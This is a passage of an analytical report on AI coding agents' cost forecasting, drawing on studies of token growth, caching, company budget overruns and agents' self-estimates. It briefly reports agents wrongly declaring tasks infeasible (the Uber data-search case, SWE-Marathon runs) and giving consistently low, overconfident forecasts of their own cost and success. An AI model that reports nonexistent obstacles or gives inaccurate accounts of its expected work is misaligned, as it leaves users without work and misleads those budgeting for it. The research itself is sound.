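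### Why the input grows so fast

Suppose the input starts at $s$ tokens, for the instructions, the tool definitions and the task, and each turn adds $d$ tokens (the model's response and the tool result) to the history that the harness resends. The input at turn $t$ is then $s + (t-1)d$, and the total over $T$ turns is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(s + (t-1)d\bigr) = Ts + \frac{d\,T(T-1)}{2}.$$

With $s$ = 5,000, $d$ = 2,000 and $T$ = 30, the total input is 150,000 + 870,000 = 1.02 million tokens. The conversation is only 65,000 tokens long at the end, so an agent that counted each piece of text once would forecast about a sixteenth of the actual input. An agent that allowed for the re-reading but expected 20 turns would forecast 480,000 tokens, underestimating the turns by a third and the tokens by more than half.

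Bai and colleagues call this growth exponential, but the formula gives quadratic growth. Doubling the run to 60 turns multiplies the input by about 3.8.

In real runs, the amount of text added varies from turn to turn, and text that arrives earlier adds more to the total input. This is because the model reads the result of turn $k$ again in each of the remaining $T-k$ turns. In a 30-turn run, a 20,000-token file opened in turn 3 adds 540,000 tokens to the total, while the same file opened in turn 28 adds 40,000. To forecast its input well, an agent would have to predict how many turns it will take, how much it will read, and in what order.

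Some of the starting context has nothing to do with the task. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) describes how Uber connected its coding agents to more than 100 internal tools. The tool definitions added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to the start of a session, whether or not the engineer needed any of the tools. In the example above, another 60,000 tokens of starting context would add 1.8 million tokens over 30 turns and nearly triple the total.

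Tool results can be even less predictable. Medisetty compared two ways of running the same five database queries. With ordinary tool calls, four used about 900 to 2,200 tokens each, but the fifth, which asked for every column of 50 rows in a wide table, used 1.43 million. That query used 900 tokens when a script ran it and returned only a summary.

A harness can limit this growth by replacing a long history with a summary. Uber's does this at 400,000 tokens, even if the model accepts a million. No single turn can then have more than 400,000 tokens of input, so over a very long run total input grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

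### What caching changes

Caching lowers the price of re-read text but doesn't reduce how much the model re-reads. The table below continues the example at the GPT-5 prices given earlier, assuming that 500 of the 2,000 new tokens in each turn are the model's output and that every re-read token comes from the cache.

| Turns | Input tokens | Cached input | Fresh input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
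| 20 | 480,000 | 5.5 cents | 5.4 cents | 10.0 cents |
| 30 | 1,020,000 | 12.0 cents | 7.9 cents | 15.0 cents |
| 60 | 3,840,000 | 46.5 cents | 15.4 cents | 30.0 cents |

With caching, the 30-turn run costs about 35 cents. It would cost \$1.43 if the provider charged the full price for all input. Caching also makes forecasting errors smaller in dollars than in tokens. An agent that expected 20 turns instead of 30 would forecast 47% of the actual input tokens but 60% of the actual bill.

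At these prices, an output token costs 80 times as much as a cached input token. Output is still the largest cost at 30 turns, but by 60 turns the model has re-read so much that cached input costs more.

Bai and colleagues found that cached input made up the largest share of both tokens and cost in every phase of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs they analyzed. They divided each run into setup (10% of turns), exploring the code (30%), fixing the bug (34%), checking the fix (17%) and closing out (10%). Output was relatively high only during setup, when the agent did most of its planning.

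Within a run, the cost of re-reading rises steadily, while new input and output cause jumps in cost. In the run on the astronomy library, new input was the main cost when the agent opened files or ran tests, and output was the main cost when it planned or wrote. An agent that knows how many turns it will take should be able to forecast the steady part fairly easily, but the jumps depend on what it finds.

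Caches also expire. According to Medisetty, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, storing it for an hour costs twice that price, and reading it back costs a tenth of it. If an engineer leaves a session for six minutes, the five-minute cache expires, and storing the history again costs 12.5 times as much as reading it would have. An agent can't know when its user will take such a break. Uber's engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes, so the company switched to the one-hour cache for interactive work. In a sample dashboard in Medisetty's post, 433 sessions cost \$4,162 in total. The cache hit rate was 95%, but the misses still cost \$1,098, about a quarter of the total.

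### One task, many possible bills

The same agent can spend different amounts on the same task. In Bai and colleagues' logs, the most expensive of a task's four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in the most extreme case one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The tasks that needed the most tokens also varied the most between runs. Differences between tasks were larger, with the highest task average about 7 million tokens above the lowest.

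The most expensive run typically costs about twice as much as the cheapest, so bad luck can explain only a limited part of a forecasting error. A forecast at the geometric mean of the two would be off by a factor of at most 1.4 in either direction. For the 30-fold gap, the factor is about 5.5. Four runs won't capture the full range, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a forecast that is ten times too low on an ordinary task.

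People's estimates of a task's difficulty are a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues compared token use on SWE-bench Verified tasks with experts' ratings of how long each task would take a professional developer. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for rankings that agree completely, was 0.32. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

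The choice of model also affects the bill, and a lower price per token doesn't always make a run cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task, including work with agents. In 32% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. A model that charges 80% less per token costs more in total if it uses over five times as many tokens. Forecasting a bill from list prices alone means assuming that all models use about the same number of tokens.

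The harness can affect cost as much as the model does. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) recorded 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of about \$40,000, or just under \$2 per run. On a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, GPT-5 in a harness called SeeAct cost \$171 for the whole set, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use cost \$1,577. Their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Since both the model and the harness changed, this comparison doesn't show how much of the ninefold gap came from each.

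### Expensive runs and failed runs

Bai and colleagues tested whether an agent's more expensive runs succeed more often, as they should if the agent spends more because it is being thorough. They ranked the four runs of each task by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy rose at first but fell for the runs with the most tokens.

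The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Opening a file a second time puts another copy into the history, and the model re-reads both copies at every later turn. A 10,000-token file reopened in turn 10 of a 30-turn run adds 200,000 tokens of input. Even on tasks that all eight models solved, around half of the file actions by Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were repeats.

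Stopping expensive runs early wouldn't necessarily make agents more accurate, since a run may be long because the agent is already in trouble. Across models, though, Kapoor and colleagues found that those using more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks, and Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern among their eight models. But in 21 of 36 comparisons, Kapoor and colleagues found that a model was no more accurate, and sometimes less, with a higher reasoning setting. The most expensive model offered the best accuracy for its cost on only one benchmark.

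Agents tend to use more tokens on tasks they fail than on tasks they solve. Bai and colleagues compared the 230 tasks that every model solved with the 100 that every model failed. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each used less than half a million more tokens per task on the failed tasks, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models keep exploring and retrying because they can't reliably detect when a task is beyond their ability. But the failed tasks were probably also harder, so failing to stop doesn't account for all of the extra tokens.

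*SWE-Effi*, a 2025 paper by Fan and colleagues, reports a larger gap. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) summarises it as finding that unresolved attempts used about four times the resources of successful ones. When failures cost more than successes, overconfidence about success can by itself produce a low cost forecast. Suppose a success costs \$1 and a failure \$4, and an agent with a 35% chance of success believes it has a 70% chance. It would expect to spend 0.7 × \$1 + 0.3 × \$4 = \$1.90, but the true average is 0.35 × \$1 + 0.65 × \$4 = \$2.95. It would underestimate the cost by about a third even though it knew the cost of each outcome. If it planned only for success, it would forecast \$1.

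*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 very long software tasks, such as writing a C compiler or copying a chat application. No combination succeeded in as many as 30% of its runs. Many runs failed because the agent stopped too early or declared the task infeasible. Quitting early saves tokens, but the average run still used 27.2 million, and the largest used 877 million, about 32 times as many. If nearly all of those were cached tokens at 50 cents per million, a tenth of the list price for input to Claude Opus 4.8, the average run would cost about \$14 and the largest about \$440. A single run that large could exceed a budget based on the typical cost of a task.

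### Company budgets

Uber's overrun in 2026 is the best documented. After its engineers took up AI coding tools, especially Anthropic's Claude Code, chief technology officer Praveen Neppalli Naga told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Uber later confirmed to Bloomberg that it had spent its full-year AI budget in four months, according to Outlook Business' *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*. Accounts differ on which budget ran out. Fortune (2026) describes it as the budget for AI coding tools, while Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) describes it as an IT budget that ran out within the first quarter.

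The forecast that failed was Neppalli Naga's, and it covered a whole company for a year. Medisetty's breakdown of Uber's spending shows how little of that an agent could have predicted:

$$\text{spending} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{prompts}}{\text{session}} \times \frac{\text{model calls}}{\text{prompt}} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{call}} \times \frac{\text{price}}{\text{token}}.$$

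When an engineer gives an agent a task, the agent might forecast how many calls it will make to the model and how many tokens each will use. The two are linked because the history gets longer with every call. The agent has no influence over how many of the engineer's colleagues start using the tools or how often they use them.

At Uber, the number of weekly users rose sevenfold between February and August 2026, and weekly requests to the models rose 9.4-fold. Requests per user therefore rose by only about a third, and most of the growth came from new users. Total spending has been fairly stable since April because each request became cheaper. With the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak. Medisetty's figures don't cover January and don't show how much each cause contributed to the overrun, but growth on this scale could exhaust a budget even if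 every agent had forecast its own costs perfectly.

Some of the overuse was deliberate. Uber ranked its software engineers on leaderboards by how much they used AI, and Amazon had a similar leaderboard. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their figures. An accurate cost forecast would not have deterred employees who were trying to use more tokens.

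Large or rising bills are even weaker evidence of bad forecasts, because a high cost is an overrun only if someone expected a lower one. One company's AI spending tripled to more than \$15 million a month, according to leaked material described in 404 Media's *Companies Are Throttling Employees’ AI Use Because It’s Too Expensive*, but the increase could have come from more users rather than more expensive runs. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Nvidia vice president Bryan Catanzaro, who told Axios that computing cost his team far more than its employees did. His team works on deep learning, so the computing cost may include much more than agents.

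Amazon's \$1.8 million bill is closer to a failed forecast for a single job. PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI* relays a Financial Times report of 30 July 2026, based on people familiar with an internal meeting. Amazon had used Claude Sonnet to match author details with listings on its shopping site. The project went 860% over budget, implying a budget of roughly \$190,000, and nobody noticed the overspending for five months. The deployment then failed. An Amazon spokesperson told PYMNTS that the report was "cherry-picking small, isolated examples", but the published statement did not dispute the amounts.

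The Next Web's *Amazon spent \$1.8m on a Claude job that failed* lists two smaller overruns discussed at the same meeting, about \$541,000 on a financial auditing tool and \$134,000 on a system for speeding up deliveries. It also explains that a badly configured AI job can run up such bills because it may keep running where ordinary software with a bug would often crash. The job can keep sending the same prompt, or work through a whole catalogue instead of a sample, until somebody notices the charges. Neither outlet says that this happened at Amazon.

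It isn't clear whether the author-matching job used an agent. A program that sends records to a model one at a time could cost just as much without an agent deciding what to do next. The known errors were made by people, who set the budget far too low and didn't check the spending.

None of these cases clearly involves a runaway run, in which a single agent keeps spending without making progress. Medisetty describes a small one at Uber. An agent asked a question about company data searched through code for 20 minutes, started two more agents, hit three errors and wrongly concluded that nobody could query the data. With access to a map of Uber's data and systems, the same model answered correctly in 38 seconds. Uber chose this example to promote the map, so it is weak evidence of how common such runs are. It is also not an example of a bad forecast, because nobody had asked the agent how long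 the search would take. Uber warns its engineers when they reach 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, but these warnings are part of a system of manager-approved spending tiers that doesn't use the agents' own forecasts.

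## How well do agents predict tokens, steps and tool calls before they start?

People set the budgets in these cases, and nobody appears to have asked an agent for an estimate. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, had each of their eight models forecast the tokens it would need for all 500 coding tasks, in sessions separate from the runs. They saw two advantages in using the agent itself as the forecaster. It can inspect the code and tools that will determine how many tokens it uses, and anyone already running an agent can ask it for a forecast without training another model.

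### Estimating a fix without writing it

The agent explored the repository before forecasting how many tokens each phase of the work would use, but it was not allowed to change source files, write new tests or submit a fix. It also had to avoid round numbers, so a forecast could look far more precise than it was.

Each model made three forecasts per task. Bai and colleagues compared these with the actual token counts, averaged over the task's four runs. Averaging smooths out some of the random variation between runs, so this test is a little easier than forecasting the token counts of a single run.

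The highest correlation between forecast and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Each Sonnet generation forecast better than the last. GPT-5.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder came fairly close to Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro was far behind on both input and output. Input was harder to forecast than output for every model except Kimi K2, which had the highest input correlation, at 0.38. Even a correlation of 0.39 is weak, because a straight line fitted to the forecasts would explain only about 15% of the variance in actual use.

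All eight models forecast too few tokens on most tasks. The shortfall was worst for input tokens, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached the millions. Output forecasts were closer to the actual counts but still too low on the more expensive tasks, according to the project page, *How Do Coding Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Neither the paper nor the page gives an average ratio of forecast to actual tokens, so the size of the bias is unknown.

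The narrow range may be reasonable, because a forecaster who knows little about individual tasks should stay close to the average. Such a forecaster would overestimate tasks that use few resources and underestimate those that use many, but over many tasks these errors would cancel out. In this experiment they didn't, because the forecasts were also too low overall.

### Did the worked example cause the low forecasts?

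The prompt included an example forecast of 1.25 million input tokens, and the models might have stayed close to that number. Bai and colleagues checked this by removing the example. Most models then failed to follow the instructions, so the check covers only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both underestimated by more without the example, especially on input tokens. Their correlations also fell, to 0.12–0.14 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.18–0.21 for GPT-5.2.

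For these two models, then, the example was not the reason the forecasts were low. If anything, it raised them. But a pull towards 1.25 million can't be all that the example contributed. If an agent mixes its own forecast $F$ with the number in the example,

$$F' = (1-w)F + w \cdot 1{,}250{,}000,$$

with the same weight $w$ on every task, the correlation with actual use doesn't change at all. Since it did change, the example probably also helped the agents work out how to make an estimate.

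The agents could have learned from the example that the model reads the same text many times. In the example's initial reading phase, the agent expects to open files containing about 130,000 tokens but forecasts 450,000 tokens of input. The harness resends the history at every turn, which the instructions never mention.

The check doesn't rule out anchoring for the other six models. Kimi K2 averaged over 1.5 million tokens per task, so copying the number in the example would have made its forecast too low for a typical run.

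### Newer models and other kinds of task

Ouyang and colleagues adapted the test for six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.8-27B. They used 144 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, plus 32 each of questions that require searching Wikipedia (Search-R1), exam-style knowledge questions (MMLU-Pro) and questions about long documents (LongBench-v2). They did explain in the prompt that text in the history counts again each time the harness resends it. The main forecast they asked for was the median number of tokens.

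The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The error is the average distance between forecast and actual use, as a percentage of mean use. The last column gives the error from always forecasting the median of past runs on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Mean tokens per run | Error of agent's forecast | Error of past median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 476,000 | 32% | 38% |
| Search-R1 | 54,000 | 69% | 84% |
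| MMLU-Pro | 51,000 | 15% | 19% |
| LongBench-v2 | 771,000 | 4% | 6% |

The agents' forecasts were more accurate than the past median in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, with errors 12% to 30% smaller. The forecasts therefore reflect some information about the individual task, but not much. The 4% error on long documents is less impressive than it looks, since the past median was off by only 6%. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the wide variation that Ouyang and colleagues report between repeated runs of the same task. Search questions were the hardest to forecast, perhaps because an agent can't predict how many searches it will need until it has the first results.

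Ouyang and colleagues don't report whether the forecasts were too high or too low, but the average bias can't be larger than the average error. GPT-5.4's forecasts therefore added up to at least 68% of the tokens it used on the coding tasks and at least 31% on the search questions.

GPT-5.4 underestimated by at most a third on the coding tasks, if it underestimated at all, a moderate error for a quantity that can vary several-fold. The prompt's explanation of resent text may have helped. The models were also newer, and the runs were fairly short, with a median of about 250,000 to 310,000 tokens for GPT-5.4, so there was less re-reading to overlook. No experiment has separated these possible causes.

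The agents were too sure of their forecasts. As mentioned earlier, only 52.7% of outcomes fell within ranges that should have contained 90%. The misses were also large, which follows from another measure that Ouyang and colleagues report, the interval score. For a 90% range, this is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome lies outside it. The average score was 3.33 million and the average width 354,000, so the average distance, counting hits as zero, was

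$$\frac{3{,}335{,}000 - 354{,}000}{20} \approx 149{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

Since 47.3% of outcomes were misses, a typical miss was about 315,000 tokens outside the range, almost as far as the range was wide.

Some of the error probably comes from things no forecaster could know before the run. Ouyang and colleagues also trained a statistical predictor on logs of past runs. On the coding tasks, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by an average of 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the agent's own forecasts, and three of the six models predicted more accurately than it did.

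Other studies found errors in both directions. Lin and colleagues tested five models on a puzzle game and on search questions, and found that first-turn estimates were more often too low than too high. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that most running-time forecasts by newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were too long. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues tested how well these newer models predict tokens.

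### Ranking tasks and quoting prices

Bai and colleagues suggest that providers could use self-forecasts to warn users about expensive tasks, or to ask for approval before starting them. That requires only a rough ranking, so a steady bias wouldn't matter. How good is the ranking? If forecast and actual use followed a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the chance that the more expensive of two random tasks also had the higher forecast would be

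$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 63% for $r = 0.39$. Suppose a provider flags the fifth of tasks with the highest forecasts. On the same assumption, about 38% of the flagged tasks would really be among the most expensive fifth, compared with 20% if it flagged tasks at random. Actual token counts are more skewed than a normal distribution, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that the warnings would be better than nothing, but that most would be false alarms and most of the expensive tasks would get no warning.

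The forecasts also cost money, though for most models less than half as much as doing the task. A forecast cost under 6% as much as the task for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Sonnet 4.5, but more than twice as much for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Neither of those two had the best correlations, so spending more didn't reliably help. A user who requested a forecast from Sonnet 4.5 for every task would have to turn down nearly a third of the work, measured by cost, to break even. With Sonnet 4, it would be cheaper to run every task without a forecast.

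In both experiments, the forecast assumed a fresh run. A better design might let the agent continue from its exploration, so that the user would not pay for the same reading twice.

A price quote requires an accurate forecast of the number of tokens, not just a correct ranking of tasks. A provider could try to fix low forecasts by multiplying them all by the same number, but this works badly if agents underestimate large tasks by a larger factor than small ones. For example, if two tasks take 0.5 million and 5 million tokens and the agent forecasts 0.4 million and 0.8 million, multiplying both forecasts by 4.6 gives almost exactly the right total. But the first customer would pay for 1.8 million tokens, almost four times the actual number, and the second for 3.7 million, about a quarter too few.

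A provider that charged for the median number of tokens would lose money, even if it forecast the median perfectly. GPT-5.4's median run on the coding tasks used 245,000 tokens in one harness and 315,000 in the other, but its mean was 476,000 because a few runs were very long.

A forecast also holds only for a particular reasoning effort and harness. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), raising Kimi K3's reasoning effort from low to maximum multiplied the cost of five coding tasks by 3.6 to 6.5. But when Ouyang and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's effort from off to low, its median run grew only from 238,000 to 273,000 tokens. The harness can matter as much as the effort setting. Qwen3.8-27B's median coding run used 212,000 tokens in OpenHands and 526,000, about two and a half times as many, in a harness from DeepSeek.

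### Turns, tool calls and fees

Researchers have tested forecasts of tokens directly, but the evidence on steps, tool calls and fees before a run is almost entirely indirect.

| Quantity | Did the agent have to forecast it? | Did researchers score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens | Yes | Yes, Bai and colleagues |
| Total tokens | Yes | Yes, Ouyang and colleagues |
| Calls to the model | Only as a step towards the token forecast | No |
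| Tool calls | Only as a step towards the token forecast | No |
| API fees | No | No |
| Use of subagents | No | No |

Bai and colleagues prompt the agent to estimate the number of tool calls and reasoning steps, but their answer format has no place for either estimate. Ouyang and colleagues similarly prompt the agent to consider how many model calls each phase will take, but they score only the token estimates.

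A low token forecast doesn't show how many turns the agent expected. In the earlier example, a 30-turn run with 2,000 new tokens per turn used 1.02 million input tokens in total. An agent that forecast 480,000 might have expected 20 turns with 2,000 new tokens each, or 30 turns with about 760 each. Low output forecasts are slightly more informative, because re-reading doesn't add to output. They suggest that agents expect to do less work than they end up doing, but don't show whether agents expect fewer turns or shorter responses.

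The number of turns is worth testing separately because small mishaps can change it. Qwen3.8-27B answered one of the long-document questions in its first model call, after 131,000 tokens. It then tried to save the answer, but a file with that name already existed. Inspecting the file, replacing it and checking the result took five more calls, each of which resent the whole document. The run used 787,000 tokens in total, six times as many as it had taken to answer the question.

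A good forecast of turns could help a user set a limit, but a low one could lead the user to stop runs that would have succeeded. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* first stopped runs at 60 turns. Of the 112 runs that hit this limit, 108 finished successfully when repeated with a limit of 120. A turn forecast wouldn't be enough to predict the bill, though. Of the paper's five tasks, one took a median of 30 turns and cost \$0.72, while another took 35 turns and cost \$0.46.

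Users care most about fees. The agents in Bai and colleagues' study returned only token counts, not dollar amounts, although the paper describes them as estimating total cost. The price also depends on how much of the input comes from the cache. At GPT-5's prices, the tokens forecast in the paper's worked example would cost \$1.75 if none of the input were cached and \$0.34 if all of it were.

Subagents could make forecasting even harder, because the first agent would have to predict how many others it will start and how much each will read. Ouyang and colleagues turned off subagents in the DeepSeek harness, and they turned off the summaries that shorten a long history in both harnesses. Uber's coding agents use both features, so even the better forecasts in these experiments may not carry over to such agents.

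## Do agents notice during a run that it will cost more than planned?

Before a run, an agent has to guess how many searches or repairs a task will take. During the run, it can see what it has spent and how far it has got, so it could correct a low forecast in time to save money. In BAGEN, Lin and colleagues tested whether agents do this by asking the agent at every turn for a range for the remaining cost, or the answer "impossible" if it no longer expected to finish within its budget. BAGEN is the closest existing test of the asymmetry between benefits and costs because a single question covers both.

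### Replaying a run

The forecasts come from replaying finished runs. After each turn except the last, Lin and colleagues gave the model the log so far and a summary of the resources used, but not the later turns or the outcome.

In an example from Lin and colleagues, a search agent has 1,400 tokens to find out which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. Its first search, which identifies Tolkien, uses 420 tokens. The agent forecasts that it will need another 450 to 700 and needs 570. After a second search, which uses 390 tokens, it forecasts 120 to 250 more and needs 180.

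Both ranges contain the actual remaining cost, so on the coverage-times-tightness measure described earlier they score

$$1 - \frac{700-450}{570} \approx 0.56 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \frac{250-120}{180} \approx 0.28.$$

The second range is about half as wide as the first, but it scores lower because the remaining cost has shrunk even more. To keep the same score, an agent has to narrow its range as fast as the remaining cost falls.

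In this study, the internal budget, which covers the model's own computation, counts only fresh tokens, not the history that the harness resends. Forgetting to count that history therefore can't explain low forecasts here, though it would make an agent badly underestimate the full cost of a run.

In the warehouse, the agent's actions commit an external budget that limits dollars, weeks and storage at once. Lin and colleagues measure storage in item-weeks, so keeping 1,000 cables for four weeks uses 4,000 item-weeks. A larger order may bring in more sales later, but it ties up cash and fills the warehouse now, so the agent can't forecast each resource separately.

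### Four environments and five models

| Environment | Task | Budget | Average turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens | 5 to 11, depending on the model |
| Search-R1 | Answer a question that needs several searches | 3,500 tokens | 2 to 10 |
| SWE-bench | Fix a real software problem | Median token use of the model's own runs | 12 to 63 |
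| Warehouse | Manage stock and cash for an electronics distributor | Dollars, weeks and item-weeks | 11 or 12 |

The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all with hidden reasoning switched off or set low. Each model made 128 runs per environment, except on SWE-bench, where it made about 64.

The warehouse task uses 22 weeks of real sales data from a US distributor. The agent starts with \$500,000 and no stock, and its orders take weeks to arrive. Its goal is to make as much money as possible, so no particular amount counts as success. Lin and colleagues therefore set a cash target and three resource limits for each run after it had finished, so that half of the runs met them and half did not. The agent had to forecast whether the run would meet targets that it had not been pursuing.

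### Narrow ranges, mostly too low

The table shows how often a range contained the actual remaining cost. It covers only runs that succeeded.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 23% | 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 45% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 21% | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

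The prompt told the model to make the range as tight as possible "while still covering" the true value. The ranges were clearly too narrow for that, since only one of the 20 combinations of model and environment reached even 50% coverage. The prompt didn't specify a confidence level such as 90%, so these figures have no exact target.

When a range missed, it was usually too low. Lin and colleagues report that low misses outnumbered high ones in all 20 combinations and at every stage of the run, though high misses became more common later. The bias toward low ranges was strongest in Gemini and Qwen3-235B and weakest in the two Claude models.

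This is good evidence of the direction of the error, but not its size. An agent whose forecasts were 5% too low on most turns would count as just as biased as one whose forecasts were 80% too low. The study doesn't report an average ratio of forecast to actual cost for these models, but Lin and colleagues have published the logs and forecasts, so someone could calculate it.

Run caps may hide part of the error. The paper describes the recorded runs as having no budget, but it also gives caps for each environment and treats runs that exceed them as failures. If a cap cuts off a run, the recorded cost is lower than the cost of finishing the task would have been, so a forecast could match the recorded cost and still be far too low for the task.

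On SWE-bench, the bias may come partly from the prompt, which suggested that the model consider typical costs, including "one or two repair iterations". That estimate might be reasonable for Opus 4.7, which averaged 12 turns, but less so for Qwen3-235B, which averaged 63. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the other environments showed the same bias without such a hint.

Lin and colleagues report only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how well agents do the work and how well they forecast. In one place they say this number refers to the hit rate of the cost ranges, and in another to forecasts of feasibility. For the 15 combinations that have a success rate, their published results give a correlation of about 0.44 between success and hit rate. This falls to about zero without Qwen3-235B, which had the lowest success rate in every environment and some of the worst ranges.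 On the search questions, for example, Opus 4.7 succeeded more often than Sonnet 4.6 (76% against 71%) but gave worse ranges.

The forecasts do contain some information about the task. In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the midpoint of each range with a simple extrapolation,

$$\hat R_k = \frac{C_k}{k}\,T - C_k,$$

where $C_k$ is the amount used after $k$ of the run's $T$ turns. If the agent has spent \$90,000 after three of 11 turns, this predicts another \$240,000. The agents usually beat the extrapolation on storage, especially early in a run, perhaps because they knew which deliveries were on the way. On dollars, the extrapolation was often just as good.

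### Why the warnings come late

Lin and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the poor forecasts. One was that the models lack the reasoning ability to forecast a budget. A small model they trained easily learned to judge feasibility, so they concluded that a lack of reasoning ability explains the models' trouble with giving precise ranges but not with judging feasibility.

They also accepted that the models were generally optimistic about the remaining cost, because the wrong estimates were so consistently too low. They found that weaker models were more optimistic, and suggest that such models are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. That pattern fits Qwen3-235B but not Gemini, which was among the most optimistic models despite tying for second place on SWE-bench.

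Lin and colleagues concluded that agents do update their forecasts during a run, because scores over all turns differed from scores on the first turn. The score, macro-F1, combines how many of the feasible and impossible cases an agent identifies with how often each of its two answers is right. Gemini's score on Sokoban was 22 points higher over all turns than on the first turn, while Qwen3-235B's on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

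These differences are hard to interpret, because macro-F1 can change even if the agent's answers don't. Suppose half of all runs fail and an agent always answers "feasible". Its macro-F1 on the first turn is 33%. If failed runs last twice as long as successful ones, only a third of forecasts come from successful runs, and the score over all turns falls to 25%. The conclusion is probably still right, since agents did change their answers near the end of failing runs, but the scores don't measure how much they learned along the way.

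The evidence is more direct for the last explanation, that agents recognise failure too late. In runs that eventually failed, agents still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. The rate dropped sharply only in the final fifth of the run.

Even that late drop may not show that the agents understood what had gone wrong. The prompt stated the budget and the tokens used so far, so an agent with 100 tokens left could call a task impossible without looking at its work. Sokoban is a better test because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in the wrong corner makes the puzzle unsolvable no matter how many tokens remain. Gemini called the task impossible at some point in 53 of its 78 failed Sokoban runs, while Opus 4.7 did so in 9 of 56.

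More information didn't reliably produce a better forecast. The same was true in the coding experiments where confidence rose or fell during a run regardless of the outcome.

### Success and cost in the same question

The published counts allow a rough comparison of the two errors if we treat an agent as predicting failure when it answers "impossible" at any point in a run, and as predicting success otherwise. This rule is generous to the agent, because a single late warning is enough. On SWE-bench, none of the sampled warnings came from a run that later succeeded, which simplifies the calculation.

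| Model | Actual success on SWE-bench | Runs with no warning | Ranges that missed the actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72% | 89% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 88% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 81% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 81% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 92% | 94% |

On this measure, the agents overestimated their success by 12 points (Gemini) to 58 points (Qwen3-235B). In Sokoban, every model overestimated it by at least 18 points. The agents were therefore too optimistic about both success and cost in the same answers, which contradicts the claim that they forecast benefits accurately and misjudge only the costs.

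We can't tell from this comparison whether the weak claim, that the cost error is larger, is true. The last column of the table shows how often the ranges missed, not by how much. The samples also differ, because Lin and colleagues scored ranges only on successful runs. That leaves out failed runs, where an agent might keep trying much longer than it expected. On the other hand, the researchers sampled only about eight turns per coding run, so the agents might have given warnings at turns that weren't sampled. This matters most for Qwen3-235B, whose runs were the longest.

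The two errors are also hard to separate because "impossible" can mean that the agent expects to fail at the task or that it expects to run out of budget. Suppose a Sokoban agent has used 1,800 of its 2,500 tokens and needs another 900, but expects to need only 500. It will wrongly call the task feasible, even if it knows exactly how to solve the puzzle. This would look like overconfidence about success, but the agent's mistake was to underestimate how many tokens it needed. On SWE-bench, where the budget was the median of the model's own token use, about half of the runs should exceed it whether or not they fix the bug. A cleaner test would have the agent predict separately whether it would succeed with no limit and how many tokens it would need.

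The short tasks are another limit. Opus 4.7 needed fewer than two turns for an average search question, so many of its runs ended before there was anything to replay. A budget of 2,500 tokens is also far below the millions that coding agents often use. Of the four environments, only SWE-bench resembles the kind of work that leads to large bills.

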